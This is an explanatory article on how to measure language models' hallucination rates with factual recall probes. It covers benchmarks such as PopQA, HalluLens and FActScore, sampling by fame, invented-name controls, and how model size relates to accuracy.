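# Measuring Hallucination Rates in Language Models of Different Sizes by Factual Recall

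## What a factual recall probe measures

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It learns facts from the enormous body of text it is trained on, such as capital cities, the boiling points of solvents, and the birth dates of people with encyclopedia entries. A factual recall probe tests how many of those facts a model can state from memory. The tester asks for a detail, gives the model no search tool or documents, and checks the reply against a reference source.

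The probe also shows how a model responds when it has not learned a fact. It may abstain by saying that it does not know, or it may state something false as if it were fact, which is roughly what people mean by hallucination. Models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) tend to recall more facts, but they do not necessarily invent less when they have not learned one. A single score can easily obscure whether a model recalls more or invents less.

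In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### How a model holds a fact, and answers without one

A language model contains no readable list of facts. Nearly all current models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one word of the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each word separately. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *MLPs are Hebbians* that earlier researchers located facts mainly in the MLPs, as key-value mappings that take an internal representation of the subject and produce a representation of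 the answer.

In the usual account of how a model answers a question about a person, an early attention layer joins the pieces of the name into one representation. MLPs then map that representation to information about the person, and a late attention layer selects the attribute needed to answer the question.

Model size matters here because it limits how many facts a model can store. Garcia and colleagues proved that an MLP with W parameters can store on the order of W / log W facts, the best rate any design could reach. They count a fact as stored when the MLP's output matches the right answer more closely than it matches any other candidate. Some candidate always matches best, so this setup returns an answer whether or not the fact was in the training data.

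*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracks learning in small models trained on artificial biographies. Each biography gave an invented person's birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and home city. The models first learned general statistics, such as which values are common. Their performance then plateaued before they began to link particular values to particular people. At the same time, they began to make confident wrong predictions about people who were not in the training data. They were less confident about these people than about those they had seen, so the models held some information that distinguished the two groups. These were toy models, but the experimenters knew exactly what the training data contained, which is not the case for any commercial model.

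So a model needs only the first stage of learning to answer fluently. Once it has learned what birth dates look like, it can write one for anybody unless something else stops it.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one internal signal in Google's Gemma 2 models that responds to names the model can recall facts about, and another that responds to unfamiliar names. When they strengthened the "unfamiliar" signal in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined to answer almost every question. When they strengthened the "familiar" signal, it invented details about a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines by default unless a familiar name turns that default off. Sometimes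 a name turns it off even though the model knows nothing else about the person. That would make hallucination more likely for people whose names the model recognizes but knows little about than for people it doesn't recognize at all.

### One question, four outcomes

Suppose a tester asks a model when a minor chemist was born, and the answer, 1871, appears in one biographical dictionary and hardly anywhere else. Broadly, four things can happen.

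| Outcome | Example reply | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "1871" | No |
| Partly correct | "In the early 1870s" | No, the reply is true but too vague |
| Wrong | "1868" | Yes |
| Abstained | "I don't know her birth year" | No |

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses these grades. One question asks for the heating value of coke, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is graded partly correct, and "28.0" is graded wrong. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025), an article that accompanies the paper by Kalai and colleagues, uses only three categories and omits the partly correct one. The rates that later sections rely on are all ratios of the number of answers in such categories.

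The grades describe replies, which are imperfect evidence of what information the model contains. The correct answer, "1871", might be a lucky guess, and a wrong answer such as "1868" might come from a model that would have given the right year if the question had been worded differently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) build a classification on the second possibility in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They call an error a semantic illusion if any rewording without added hints produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none does and no reply expresses doubt.

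Hedged answers are hard to grade. A model might reply, "perhaps 1868, but I'm not sure." Jackson and colleagues grade a reply "not attempted" only if it gives no answer, so they would presumably count this one as wrong. Kim and colleagues would classify it as expressed uncertainty, which they do not treat as hallucination. Two careful testers could therefore publish different hallucination rates from the same replies.

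### Does every factual error deserve the name?

Researchers have not settled whether an error must be confident or plausible to count as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35 percent defined it that way. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

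*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection. It defines a hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's training text or the user's input, and treats factual accuracy as a separate matter. Under this definition, if the biographical dictionary misprinted the chemist's birth year as 1868 and the model repeated it, the model would have made a factual error without hallucinating. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) instead counts any observable claim as a hallucination if it is false according to the chosen reference, wherever the claim came from.

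Bang and colleagues have a point that different errors need different remedies. A model that accurately repeats a misprint from its training text needs better data, and teaching it to abstain more would not obviously help. But their definition is hard to apply because testers seldom have the training text. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. In practice, most probes use a broader definition and count any false or unsupported claim that a model states as fact. "Fabrication" is a useful narrower word for invented details about a person or a work.

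The broad sense of "hallucination" causes problems when it includes errors that have nothing to do with memory. According to Liu and colleagues, the term first described machine translations that departed from the source sentence, then summaries containing material that the source document did not support, and only later false statements about the world. Two of their examples show the difference. In one, a model given a news article about a company missing analysts' expectations writes in its summary that the company exceeded them. In the other, a model with no documents names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. Only the second kind of error belongs in a recall probe, because the model had only its parameters to draw on.

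Web search makes it less clear which errors count as hallucinations. In December 2024 the programmer Simon Willison described a Google AI summary that presented a sequel to the film *Encanto* as real and included a release date. The details came from a wiki of fan-made ideas. Some readers objected to the word hallucination because the model had summarized its search results, and Willison agreed that this was not the classic kind.

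Models also rank differently on the two abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on questions answered from memory and on answers that had to stick to a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1 percent on memory and 36.2 percent on documents, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7 and 69.9 percent. A hallucination rate from a summarization test is therefore a poor guide to recall, and vice versa.

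### Why ask about people's lives

Biographical details are easy to check. A birth date is right or wrong, and for a great many people a reference source settles it.

The facts in a recall probe should be hard to work out from other information. OpenAI's article gives the example of pet photographs, from which a program can learn to tell cats from dogs but can't determine a pet's birthday. A person's birthday is just as hard to work out, and it has 364 wrong answers and only one right one. Zucchet and colleagues chose artificial biographies for this reason. No fact in them follows from another, so a correct answer has to come from memory rather than reasoning.

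In real biographies, a model can sometimes guess a fact without recalling it. A surname can hint at a country of birth. A model that can place a chemist in the late nineteenth century has perhaps a one-in-forty chance of guessing her birth year, much better than its chance of guessing the exact day. An employer or a thesis title is harder to guess, though a thesis title is also harder to grade.

The third advantage is range, since everybody has a birth date. A tester can ask the same question about famous people and about those in the long tail, meaning the many people and facts that appear rarely in training text. General trivia is less suited to this because the question changes along with the difficulty. The drawback is that the results cover only people. Jackson and colleagues found that the leading models across their six subject domains came from three different laboratories, so a good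 record on birth dates may not carry over to law or medicine.

### What "size" means, and what travels with it

The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters. In a dense model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, every parameter is used to process every token (a word or word fragment). A mixture-of-experts model replaces many of its MLPs with sets of parallel ones, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Its size can therefore be given as total parameters or as the parameters active for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has about 671 billion parameters in total, more than Llama 3.1 405B, but only roughly 37 billion are active for any one token, less than a tenth of Llama's count. Experts are MLPs, so if MLPs hold facts, the total seems the more natural guide to how much a model could store, but this inference from the storage theory needs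 testing.

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, most obviously in their training data. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with same-sized ones trained on anonymized text. At 1.7 billion parameters, the ordinary model answered 34.7 percent of a standard set of recall questions correctly, and the anonymized one 3.9 percent. An anonymized model with 3 billion parameters scored 3.8 percent, well below the 12.5 percent of an ordinary model with only 135 million. This intervention is extreme, but it shows that parameters only provide the capacity to store facts, which the model has to learn from its training text.

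Gentler changes, such as extra training, can also affect a model's recall score. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) gave an 11-billion-parameter model extra training on sentences with names and dates blanked out, which raised its score on a trivia test from 50.1 to 60.5. Without that training, going from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters raised the score by less, from 43.4 to 50.1.

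A factual recall probe also reflects post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model answers and when it abstains. Developers revise post-training between releases, so its effects are hard to separate from those of a model's generation. Bang and colleagues tested two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, versions 3.1 and 3.3, on questions drawn from Wikipedia. The older model declined 52 percent of the questions and the newer one 20 percent. Correct answers rose from 30 to 40 percent of all questions, while wrong answers, calculated from the same figures, rose from about 18 to about 40 percent. Size can't explain these differences because both models have the same number of parameters. A chart of error rate against parameter count would show two points far apart on the same vertical line, and a chart with only one of them would be misleading.

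The cleanest comparisons use models of different sizes with the same design and the same known training text. *NanoKnow* (2026) does this with the small open nanochat models, and their accuracy when answering without being given documents still rises with size on both of the paper's question sets. So size has an effect of its own, but it is hard to isolate among commercial models.

Closed models are the hardest to compare by size because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally do not publish parameter counts for their leading systems. Outsiders can only guess from names and prices. In documentation for o3 and o4-mini quoted by Willison, OpenAI attributes o4-mini's weaker result on questions about people to its being a smaller model with less world knowledge. That explanation may well be right, but OpenAI has not published either model's size, so outsiders cannot plot the two results against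 parameter count.

### A short history

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) began the modern line of tests with LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test. LAMA turned facts, including birth dates and birthplaces, into sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" and checked how highly a model ranked the right word. The format suited the models of the day, but *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) warns that it can understate what newer text-generating models recall. In 2020 Roberts and colleagues had models answer ordinary questions without documents, a task they called closed-book question answering. Scores rose steadily from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, and the researchers remarked in passing that their model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure." FActScore (2023) grades a whole generated biography claim by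 claim. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) returned to short questions and records declined answers separately from wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues (2025) went further by telling the model to answer only if it is confident and subtracting wrong answers from right ones in their main score.

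## Choosing the people and the facts to ask about

Before asking a model for birth dates, a tester has to decide whose birth dates to ask for. That choice can change the error rate (wrong answers divided by all questions) several times over. Suppose a tester asks one model about 1,000 famous people and 1,000 obscure ones, with these invented results:

| Sample | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate |
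|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 900 | 60 | 40 | 6% |
| Obscure | 100 | 540 | 360 | 54% |

The error rate is nine times higher in the obscure sample, but in both samples, when the model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 60 percent of the time and abstains 40 percent of the time. The error rates differ only because the model answers correctly about a smaller share of the obscure people. A tester could get any rate between 6 and 54 percent by mixing the samples. An even mix gives 30 percent, and nine famous people for every obscure one gives about 11 percent, so a published error rate means little without a description of the sample.

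### Fame as a stand-in for training frequency

Testers sort people by a public measure of fame, most often the number of views of a person's Wikipedia page. Sorting them by how often they appear in the model's training text would be ideal, but testers seldom have that text, and counting names across trillions of words takes a lot of computing even when they do.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) used page views to build PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. They took facts from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, where each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a film, "director" and a person. They chose 16 relations and wrote one question template for each, such as "In what city was [subject] born?" They counted a reply as correct if it contained any answer listed in Wikidata.

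A random draw from Wikidata would consist almost entirely of obscure subjects. To get enough famous ones for PopQA, Mallen and colleagues counted how often each subject's name appeared in an 800-megabyte sample of web text. For each fact they drew a random number R between 0 and 1, and kept the fact only if the count f was greater than exp(8R − 6). If f is a plain count, this rule keeps every subject named eight or more times and three-quarters of those named once. It drops every subject that never appears in the sample, so PopQA's least-known subjects are less obscure than they may seem.

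The ten models tested on PopQA date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. GPT-3 answered 35 percent of all the questions correctly, but its davinci-003 version answered only 19 percent of the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects. Two GPT-Neo models, with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, scored 15 and 16 percent on those questions. PopQA measures only whether an answer is correct, so the other 81 percent of davinci-003's replies may include some that gave no answer. The correlation between a subject's popularity and correctness was roughly 0.4 for davinci-003, so popularity is a useful guide to correctness but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

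Fame still affects the error rates of newer models. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests models on questions with two scientists as the candidate answers. When at least one of the two was in the top 1 percent by fame, the error rate fell from 10.9 to 5.1 percent for one GPT configuration, and it fell for all seven other configurations too.

### How good a guide are page views?

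When a developer publishes a model's training text, researchers can compare page views with how often people's names appear in it. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, did this with OLMo, an open model trained on 7.4 trillion tokens. They sampled 5,000 people from Wikidata, counted their names in the text, and kept the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. Across these 400 people, the rank correlation between mentions and page views was 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

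That figure overstates how well page views measure fame, because the sample contains only the two extremes, which almost any measure of fame would tell apart. The correlation was 0.56 among the 200 most-mentioned people and 0.003, effectively zero, among the 200 least-mentioned. So page views can separate famous people from obscure ones, but they can't rank the obscure ones.

Broad groups are therefore safer than fine ones. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) divides its Chinese Wikipedia subjects into three groups, with boundaries at 1,000 and 100,000 page views a month, and draws equal numbers from each. Instead of page views, Bang and colleagues use a page's centrality in a network of Wikipedia pages. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views with five other signals, including the length of the page and the number of links to it. A combined score may not rank obscure people any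 better, since its signals also come from Wikipedia and similar databases.

Citation counts are a natural alternative for researchers and their papers. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 to recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen references were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 described papers that do not exist. Among the real papers, the logarithm of the citation count correlated at 0.75 with how closely the reference matched the true one. Above about 1,200 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced references almost word for word. But GPT-4.1 chose the papers itself, and the median reference had 818 citations, so this sample provides little evidence about rarely cited work.

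Some studies find little or no link between how well known a subject is and how accurate models are about it. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), 51 to 54 percent of the statements made by Meta's Llama 4 Scout were correct, whether the subjects were popular or obscure. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a medical concept is and how often models invent a code for it. However, that paper measured frequency in hospital discharge summaries, which are rarely published, so the counts may have little to do with how often the concepts appear in training text.

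Models can also get a fact wrong when it is present in the training text. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) found in *HALOGEN* that when models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the right one was often in public training collections. Errors about famous subjects may also differ in kind from errors about obscure ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors in which LLaMA-3-8B responds only weakly to the subject's name from errors in which its internal response is as strong as when it answers correctly. Weak-response errors made up 94 percent of all answers about the least-viewed subjects and 34 percent of those about the most-viewed. Strong-response errors arose mainly with popular subjects, so a tester who asks only about obscure people would see few of them.

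### People without a Wikipedia page

A sample drawn from Wikipedia or Wikidata leaves out most of the people a user might ask about, and it skews male. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) report that in *FactNet*, their very large collection of Wikidata facts matched to Wikipedia text, 77 percent of the people with a recorded sex or gender are male.

For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) instead drew their subjects from real use, extracting names of people, places, products and other things from a million conversations between users and chatbots. Of the 7,917 subjects they kept, 52 percent had no Wikipedia page. They asked 15 models for a paragraph about each subject and checked every claim against web pages. On a strict score that gives credit only when every claim in the paragraph is correct, all eight models they compared did worse on subjects without a Wikipedia page.

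Zhao and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more on such subjects. That is likely, but the strict score doesn't quite establish it. A model that declines to answer also gets zero, so some of the drop could come from sensible abstention. There may also be less evidence on the web about these subjects, which would make true claims look unsupported. When Zhao and colleagues reviewed the claims their system had flagged for three models, about a fifth to a quarter were not real mistakes. They also removed every name for which they found no usable web page, so even this sample excludes the most obscure subjects.

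People were a hard category for most of the models. For Mistral-7B, web pages supported 59 percent of claims about people and 85 percent of claims about places. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, at 88 and 94 percent. Claude 3 Haiku did best on people, with 94 percent, but it declined to write about 27 percent of all subjects, which in effect left it with an easier sample. When Zhao and colleagues compared the five leading models only on subjects that all five had written about, GPT-4o moved ahead of Claude 3 Haiku, by 95.1 to 93.7 percent.

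### Some facts are easier to guess

The kind of fact matters as well as the person, because a low error rate can come from knowledge or from easy guesses. Suppose a model knows half the answers and always guesses at the rest. Its error rate is about 49 percent if one guess in 40 succeeds, as might happen with birth years, but 30 percent if two in five succeed, as might happen with countries. In general, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the others with success rate g has an error rate of (1 − k)(1 − g).

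PopQA contains clear cases of guessing by the models. Accuracy on "In what country is [subject]?" was high and showed no trend with the subject's fame, and Mallen and colleagues suspect that the models used clues in the names. Models also tended to give the most common answer when a relation had few possible ones, such as "red" for questions about color. Mallen and colleagues also tested an older dataset, EntityQuestions, in which some questions contained the answer. One asked for the capital of the "canton of Marseille-Belsunce", which is Marseille. Many of these questions were about obscure places, which could make obscure subjects look easier than moderately famous ones.

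Shen and colleagues compared kinds of fact directly. They put 2,000 questions to GPT-4o without any documents, divided equally among four types of fact and spread over several languages. In English, the results were as follows:

| Type of fact | Wrong | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% | 63.4% | 2.4% |
| Relations to people and organizations | 31.7% | 65.8% | 2.5% |
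| Quantities | 16.5% | 80.9% | 2.6% |
| Places | 12.8% | 84.8% | 2.4% |

Guessing could explain the difference between dates and places, since places are usually easier to guess. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o made half as many errors on quantities as on dates, because the height of a mountain is at least as hard to guess as a birth date. One possible reason is that quantity questions tend to concern mountains, cities and buildings, which may be better known than the typical person in Wikidata. Shen and colleagues balanced their sample by type of fact and by language, but not by fame, so the table can't separate the effect of fame from that of guessing.

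GPT-4o's wrong answers were often real facts that answered a different question. It confused related subjects with similar names in 34 percent of them, and substituted one date for another, such as a death date for a birth date, in 28 percent. Its error rate was twice as high in the group of languages with the least text available (44 percent) as in the group that includes English (22 percent).

Affiliations belong with the relations in this table, but people change jobs, so a question about an employer needs a date. Without one, the model may give an answer that was once true. For works, Niimi found that GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than journal names and volume numbers, and hardly learned publication years. The result for titles is partly due to the method, because Niimi decided whether a paper existed mainly by matching its title. A reference with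 a badly wrong title would therefore have counted as an invented paper.

### Asking about things that do not exist

A tester who asks about a real but obscure person can't always tell whether a surprising detail is false or just missing from the reference source. An invented name removes that doubt, because any detail the model gives about it is fabricated. Since no model can have learned anything about an invented person, the question tests only whether the model abstains when it should.

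Bang and colleagues include such a test in HalluLens. They recombined the words of real names to make 8,000 fake names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". They also had language models make up 1,950 businesses, events and products, and searched the web to confirm that none existed. They then asked 13 models to describe these things, and another language model judged whether each reply treated the thing as real. The middle column below comes from their separate test of answerable questions drawn from Wikipedia.

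| Model | Declined answerable questions | Treated invented things as real |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 86.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B does well on invented names, but it also declines most questions that have answers. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on invented names. Google's Gemma 2 models declined every question about medicines and so made no errors there. Invented names therefore work best as controls alongside questions about real subjects.

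The results also depend on how the tester makes up the names. GPT-4o accepted 66 percent of the recombined names but only 19 percent of the made-up businesses, events and products. Models are also less likely to accept names they generated themselves. Mistral Nemo, for example, accepted fewer of its own names than of other models' names, so Bang and colleagues combined names from several models.

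Models also accepted more invented businesses and events in moderately well-known places than in famous or obscure ones. Bang and colleagues suggest that these places lie near the edge of a model's knowledge, where it has enough information for the question to seem familiar but too little to rule out the business or event.

The wording of a question can push a model toward claiming knowledge. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues asked 57 models how much they knew about 200 invented bacteria. The best models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5 percent of cases, and the worst in about 65 percent. If "limited" knowledge also counts as a hallucination, the worst figure rises to 92 percent. But one of the three question formats had no "I don't know" option, so "limited" was the most modest answer available. These figures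 also measure how often models claimed knowledge, not how often they invented details.

None of these names belonged to people. Ravichander and colleagues made a control for people by pairing real historical figures whose lives did not overlap. They built 1,500 pairs from 400 well-known people and asked models to describe, for example, the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Ferrando and colleagues and Anthropic found that a familiar name can switch off a model's tendency to decline, so pairing two familiar names catches errors that invented names can miss. However, the question asserts that the meeting happened, and a model might go along with it even if it would answer an ordinary question about Watt's life correctly.

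### When the questions reach the training data

A recall probe can mislead when the model's training text includes the test itself. If a tester publishes a list of obscure chemists with their birth dates, and a developer later trains a model on it, the model can learn the dates from the list. The chemists' pages still get few views, so the chemists still count as obscure, and the probe overstates how well the model recalls obscure facts. Bang and colleagues give PopQA a low rating for protection against this kind of leak.

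Their remedy is to write new questions for every evaluation. They sort about 45,000 Wikipedia pages into ten difficulty groups by centrality and pick 500 pages at random from each. A language model writes a question about a random section of each page and then, in a separate step, answers it from that section. If the section doesn't contain the answer, the model writes another question. Each evaluation gets 5,000 questions with roughly the same mix of difficulty.

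New questions are only useful if the scores remain comparable. Over three rounds, the standard deviation of each model's scores averaged 0.56 percentage points for correct answers and 1.01 points for the share of attempted answers that were wrong. A ten-point gap between two models would therefore remain if the questions changed, but a one-point gap might not. One weakness is that Llama 3.1 70B generated the reference answers and judged the replies, but was also one of the models tested.

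Invented names also need to be replaced, because a later model's training data may identify them as fake. New questions don't help if a developer trains the model more heavily on Wikipedia. The model would then know more of the facts, but its score would overstate how much it knows about people who have no Wikipedia page.

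## Checking a generated biography claim by claim

A request for a whole biography, unlike a question about a birth date, doesn't specify which facts the model has to supply, and the reply usually mixes true and false statements. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40 percent of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained both, so judging each sentence as a whole would be too coarse. They split each biography into atomic claims, short statements that each hold one piece of information, and checked every claim separately. The resulting score measures factual precision, the share of claims that a reference source supports.

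### From a request to a score

The tester sends the model "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. The tester uses simple rules to find replies in which the model declines to answer, and leaves them out of the score. A second language model then splits each remaining biography, sentence by sentence, into atomic claims. Min and colleagues used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, for this step.

For each claim, a search program finds the five best-matching passages on the person's Wikipedia page. A judge model reads the passages and the claim, then answers the question "True or False?" The claim is counted as supported if the answer is "True" and unsupported if it is "False". Unsupported claims include those that Wikipedia contradicts and those it doesn't mention.

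If a biography y contains T claims and Wikipedia supports S of them, its score is

f(y) = S / T

The model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the people it wrote about. Every biography has equal weight, regardless of length. A model that declines to write about obscure people removes them from its average, which will usually raise its score. Min and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the share of declined requests and the average number of claims per biography alongside the score.

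Very short texts cause a similar problem, since a biography consisting of one true claim scores 100 percent. The published definition doesn't correct for this, but the released code by default lowers the score of any text with fewer than ten claims, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Two testers could therefore give a model that writes very short biographies different FActScores, depending on whether they kept the penalty.

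### A biography scored by hand

Suppose a model writes this about an invented chemist, Ada Brenner:

> Ada Brenner was an Austrian chemist born in Graz in 1868. She studied at the University of Vienna and received her doctorate in 1899. Her thesis dealt with alkaloids. She later became a professor in Prague, whose university dates from 1348. She died in 1940.

Her Wikipedia page, also invented, gives her birth year as 1871, says that she taught at a school in Linz, and doesn't mention the subject of her thesis.

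| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Brenner was Austrian | Supported |
| Brenner was a chemist | Supported |
| She was born in Graz | Supported |
| She was born in 1868 | Unsupported (1871) |
| She studied at the University of Vienna | Supported |
| She received her doctorate in 1899 | Supported |
| Her thesis dealt with alkaloids | Unsupported (not mentioned) |
| She became a professor in Prague | Unsupported (a school in Linz) |
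| Prague's university dates from 1348 | Irrelevant |
| She died in 1940 | Supported |

Wikipedia supports six of the ten claims, so the biography scores 60 percent. If the tester had accepted only sentences that were entirely correct, the biography would have scored two out of five, or 40 percent.

The ninth claim is true, but it appears only because of the false claim about Prague. Min and colleagues' human checkers had a third label, "irrelevant", for such claims and for material unrelated to the person. The published figures show that irrelevant claims stay in the denominator and so lower the score just as false ones do. Excluding them would raise ChatGPT's score from 58 to about 65 percent, and that of PerplexityAI, a model connected to a search engine, from 71.5 to about 85 percent.

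### Scores by fame and by size in 2023

Min and colleagues first paid freelance fact-checkers about $4 per biography to label the claims. The biographies were of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, chosen to span five levels of fame and four world regions. When two checkers labeled the same biographies, they agreed on 88 to 96 percent of claims, depending on the model. Some of the disagreements had no clear answer. For example, one biography called the actor Chadwick Boseman a producer, but he had produced only one music video.

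InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent and ChatGPT 58.3 percent. PerplexityAI scored 71.5 percent, but it could look things up, so its score doesn't measure recall. As with short questions, the subject's fame made a large difference. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the least known.

Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggested that models may start with facts that are common in training text, such as nationality and profession, or that early errors may lead to later ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations on GPT-4o in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. Precision fell from 94.5 percent in 100-word biographies to 90.5 percent in 500-word ones. They then put errors into the opening sentence and had GPT-4o continue from there. The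 errors had little lasting effect, as precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2 percent, compared with 90.8 percent after the original opening. The researchers conclude that the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably. Because length affects precision, a tester who compares two models should ask both for biographies of the same length.

For a larger comparison, Min and colleagues used the automated version on 12 models, with 500 new people. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, later rescored ten of the models' biographies, using freely available models to split and judge the claims. Six of the ten appear here:

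| Model | Min and colleagues, ChatGPT as judge | Min and colleagues, Llama-based judge | Lage and Ostermann |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| Alpaca 13B | 47.7 | 40.3 | 30.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9 | 36.9 | 29.1 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

The Alpaca models give the clearest evidence on size because they come from one family, never declined to write a biography, and made about 17 claims per biography at every size. The 65-billion-parameter version scored six to eight points higher than the 13-billion one under all three methods. With ChatGPT as judge, that works out to roughly 7.6 unsupported claims per biography instead of 8.7, a modest improvement given that the model is five times as large. Across families, size was a poor guide to accuracy. StableLM and Vicuna both have 7 billion parameters,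 but Vicuna scored more than twice as high.

A precision score doesn't measure how many claims a model makes. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had almost the same precision, but GPT-4 wrote 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT wrote 37. Going by the first column, GPT-4's average biography therefore had more supported claims (about 44, compared with 26) and more unsupported ones (about 16, compared with 11).

The choice of method changed GPT-4's score by 23 points but hardly changed the ranking. FActScores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same splitter, judge and reference source. A judge that is more accurate on individual claims can still produce a less accurate total. ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately than the Llama-based judge, but most of its mistakes raised the model's score. The Llama-based judge's mistakes largely canceled out, and its totals came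 within 1.4 points of the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but its total for PerplexityAI was almost ten points too low. Testers can correct for such bias if they have some human verdicts to compare with.

### Searching the web and rewarding coverage

FActScore covers only people with Wikipedia pages, and it gives no credit for including more facts. In 2024 Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed both limits with LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, and SAFE, a method for checking the answers. *IUQ* (2026) describes LongFact as having 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, including chemistry and historical events.

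SAFE also starts by splitting the answer into claims. A language model then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title. The model discards claims that are irrelevant to the question, runs Google searches for each remaining claim (five by default), and decides whether the results support it.

To reward coverage, Wei and colleagues combined precision with a form of recall. The tester picks a number K, the count of supported claims that a full answer should contain. With S supported claims out of T,

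P = S / T

R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

Brenner's biography has a precision of 0.6. If K is 20, the biography's recall is 6/20, or 0.3, and its F1@20 is 0.4. Once a text has K supported claims, adding more doesn't raise its recall.

Wei and colleagues tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude and PaLM families. Dataconomy (2024) reported that larger models tended to do better. But a higher F1@K doesn't show that a model hallucinates less. Suppose a small model writes 25 claims, 20 of them supported, and a large one writes 80, 60 of them supported. At K = 60, the small model scores 0.47 and the large one 0.86. Yet the large model has lower precision (75 percent versus 80) and makes four times as many unsupported claims.

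Recall is still useful because a model can raise its precision by saying almost nothing. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods for making models more factual. One method cut the average biography to about three words. That version had the highest precision of all, 0.37, but an F1@20 of only about 0.04.

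The weak point is K, which has no natural value even though the score depends on it. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies from the untrained Llama model at 0.44 with K = 5 and at 0.33 with K = 29. A common choice for K is the median number of claims in the answers being compared, which depends on which models take part. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) objects that this median says little about how many claims a complete answer would need. VeriFact (2025) measures coverage more directly. It compares the answer with a prepared set of facts that the answer should contain, as *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) explains. Somebody has to prepare that set for every question, but the result doesn't depend on how much other models wrote.

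### True claims that Wikipedia leaves out

The claim about Brenner's thesis might be true. If a university register confirmed it, the correct score for her biography would be 70 percent instead of 60. Min and colleagues checked 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people against the whole web. Three were true, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that her Wikipedia page didn't mention.

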